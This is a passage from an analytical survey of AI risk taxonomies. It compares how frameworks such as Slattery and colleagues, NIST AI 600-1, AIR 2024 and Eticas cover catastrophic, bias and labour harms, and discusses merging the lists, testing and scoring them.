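| Slattery and colleagues, by subject | Category | Category | Category | Mention | Category | Category |
| Critch and Russell | Mention | Mention | Mention | Absent | Mention | Mention |
| *NIST AI 600-1* | Category | Absent | Category | Absent | Mention | Absent |
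| AIR 2024 | Category | Mention | Category | Mention | Mention | Category |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Category | Mention | Category | Category | Mention | Category |
| Uuk and colleagues | Category | Category | Category | Mention | Mention | Category |
| China, version 2.0 | Category | Category | Category | Absent | Mention | Category |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Category | Category | Out of scope | Absent | Out of scope | Category |
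| Eticas | Mention | Mention | Category | Absent | Mention | Absent |

No list has a category for each of the six harms, though the one by Slattery and colleagues covers five. None gets the top grade, because nobody is required to act on any of them.

The wider lists cover data workers less well than the ethics taxonomies, three of which have a category for them. They also tend to put state tracking of a minority under a general heading such as privacy or fundamental rights. So they add catastrophic risks but often lose detail on rights and labour. Nine lists are too few to prove that merging causes this loss, and several were not meant to include everything in the ethics taxonomies.

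### One epidemic in three taxonomies

To see what a combined list does with both sets of harms, suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen and starts an epidemic. Hospitals run out of intensive-care beds and use a second AI model to decide who gets one. Like the health-care algorithm that discriminated against Black patients, this model estimates need from past spending, so it ranks Black patients below white patients who are no sicker. Of 5,000 people who die, 100 would have lived if the ranking had been fair.

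| Taxonomy | The attack | The ranking of patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Weapons and mass harm: human, intentional | Unfair discrimination: AI, unintentional | Two entries with no link between them |
| Critch and Russell | Type 3, 4 or 5, depending on who counts as a creator and what the developer foresaw | Type 3, or type 4 if the developer knew of the bias | One entry only if nobody is accountable for the whole, and then nothing about race |
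| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malicious use: biological risks | No section on bias | The second half disappears |

The split in the first row makes sense for many purposes, because different people have to prevent the two failures. But neither entry records that the epidemic made the bias deadly. All 5,000 deaths would be counted as deaths from biological weapons, while the discrimination might be counted as a single incident.

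The attack is hard to place in Critch and Russell's scheme because their questions are about a technology's creators, and the terrorist didn't create the chatbot. On a literal reading, the attack is criminal weaponization only if adapting or misusing a system counts as creating it. Otherwise, its type depends on whether the chatbot's developer foresaw the danger.

The three levels proposed by Weidinger and colleagues work better for this case. Testers would check both models separately, then study whether doctors follow the rankings when exhausted and short of time. At the level of society, they would compare death rates between groups during the epidemic. That comparison would reveal the 100 deaths, but probably too late to prevent most of them.

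### One list, unequal tests and duties

Listing both sets of harms does not ensure that anyone acts on both. Eticas has run its full procedure, from test to grade, in only two of its 10 categories, privacy and bias. A company that adopted the whole Eticas list would still have no ready-made Eticas test for whether a model helps with a pathogen. Copying OpenAI's thresholds would likewise leave it without a ready-made test for bias.

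Users' existing obligations largely determine which half of the list gets attention. Leung (2026), in *NIST AI 600-1*, advises banks on applying NIST's 12 categories and names three as immediate priorities: false statements by chatbots, harmful bias, and dependence on outside suppliers of models. Bias is a priority because US law forbids discrimination in lending. CBRN weapons are not among the three, which is reasonable for a bank, but a frontier developer would have reason to put them first.

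Laws similarly name more risks than they require action on. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues found that the non-binding explanatory passages of EU law covered 23 of the 45 mid-level risk categories in their taxonomy, while the AI Act's mandatory requirements for AI systems covered only seven.

Tests also cover these harms unevenly. When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed evaluations of generative AI in October 2023, they found 83 on how models represent people but few on dangerous information, human autonomy, or harm to jobs and the environment. Even those 83 covered little of the subject, since 60 dealt only with text and many tested for bias by gender or skin colour but not by age, religion or disability. Frontier developers now routinely test whether their models help with weapons, so the survey is out of date on that point. There is less sign of progress on labour, since few developers report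 on their data workers.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude from their audits that most real failures are failures of governance. They write that AI systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before deployment. Eticas sells such checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits what happened with Grok, where a simple test before release could have exposed the problem.

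### Objections to merging

Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, complain that research often treats each kind of AI risk in isolation and lacks a coherent framework that applies everywhere. Galdon Clavell and colleagues doubt that one framework should apply everywhere, because a list that serves one group well will frustrate another. Researchers need long catalogues, developers need lists that follow the stages of building a system, policymakers need principles they can agree on, and auditors need risks they can test.

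They also warn that a broad heading can hide several different tasks. An auditor needs statistics on the people a tool ranked to find out whether it gives women worse outcomes. Judging whether a model demeans a group requires analysing its content and consulting that community. Checking whether bias grows over time takes long-term monitoring. A team with one box marked "fairness" may do the first and consider all three done. A taxonomy can also be too detailed, because few audit teams can work through 314 entries.

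Another danger is that two results look comparable but mean different things. For example, the EU's Code of Practice applies the word "systemic" to biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use it for the results of widespread use, such as job losses, and put biological weapons and loss of control in their other two groups. Adding up the "systemic risks" from both documents would therefore combine different kinds of risk.

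Numbers can be misleading in the same way, even within a single risk. Eticas grades severity from 0 to 5. A model that reveals personal data a user gave it to someone else in 51% of trials scores 4. A model that reveals memorised training data at the same rate scores 5, because the people affected never knew the model had their data. If two kinds of privacy leak need different scales, there is little reason to expect one scale to work for both a privacy leak and a pathogen.

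These objections are stronger against a single ranking or total than against a shared checklist, which can keep separate definitions, tests and experts for each harm. The loss of detail on data workers justifies adding an entry rather than keeping the lists apart.

### Shared tests and scores

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns the categories of AIR 2024 into a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for models, so testers can check one model for harms from all of the taxonomy's four main groups. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call this an unusual step towards measurement but note that it tests only the model. The benchmark can show whether a model will help a manager spy on staff, but not how many managers do so or how many people lost their jobs.

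A shared description of risks may be easier to achieve than a shared score. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk on seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, and whether the harm spreads to outsiders. Chin applies these dimensions only to catastrophic risks, but a team could also use them to describe the risks of a hiring tool. This would show, for example, that limiting who can use a model helps against deliberate misuse but does little about accidental bias.

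People can still disagree about how to classify a harm on these dimensions. Chin classifies the harm from CBRN weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved. This is an odd description of an epidemic, which would kill many people with no connection to the attacker or the AI.

Any combined score also has to avoid averages. Suppose model A scores 5 for severity on help with pathogens and 1 on bias, while model B scores 3 on both. Both models average 3, although model A may be far too dangerous to release. Weidinger and colleagues similarly warn that merging several tests into one result can hide worse performance for some groups.

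Eticas instead takes the highest severity and notes whether the problem is isolated or widespread. Its worked example uses published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model never revealed an email address when asked for one without examples. It did so in 51% of trials when the prompt included one example of such a leak, and in 84% when it included three. The average across the three conditions is 45%, but Eticas gave the model its lowest grade, E, because of the worst result. Outsiders can check this grade but not most others, because Eticas keeps the scales for its remaining tests private.

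A risk score matters more if someone has to act on it. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a Canadian rule, in force since 2019, for federal systems that automate decisions about people. Before using such a system, officials must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. At the highest level, which can include immigration and parole decisions, the department needs outside reviewers, plain explanations and a human who can overrule the system. The Treasury Board can suspend a project if officials ignore the process.

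This resembles a capability threshold, but the level depends on what a decision could do to people rather than on how capable the model is. An integrated framework could use both kinds of threshold, with separate scales for pathogens and parole decisions, and name a person who must act when a system reaches the threshold on either scale.
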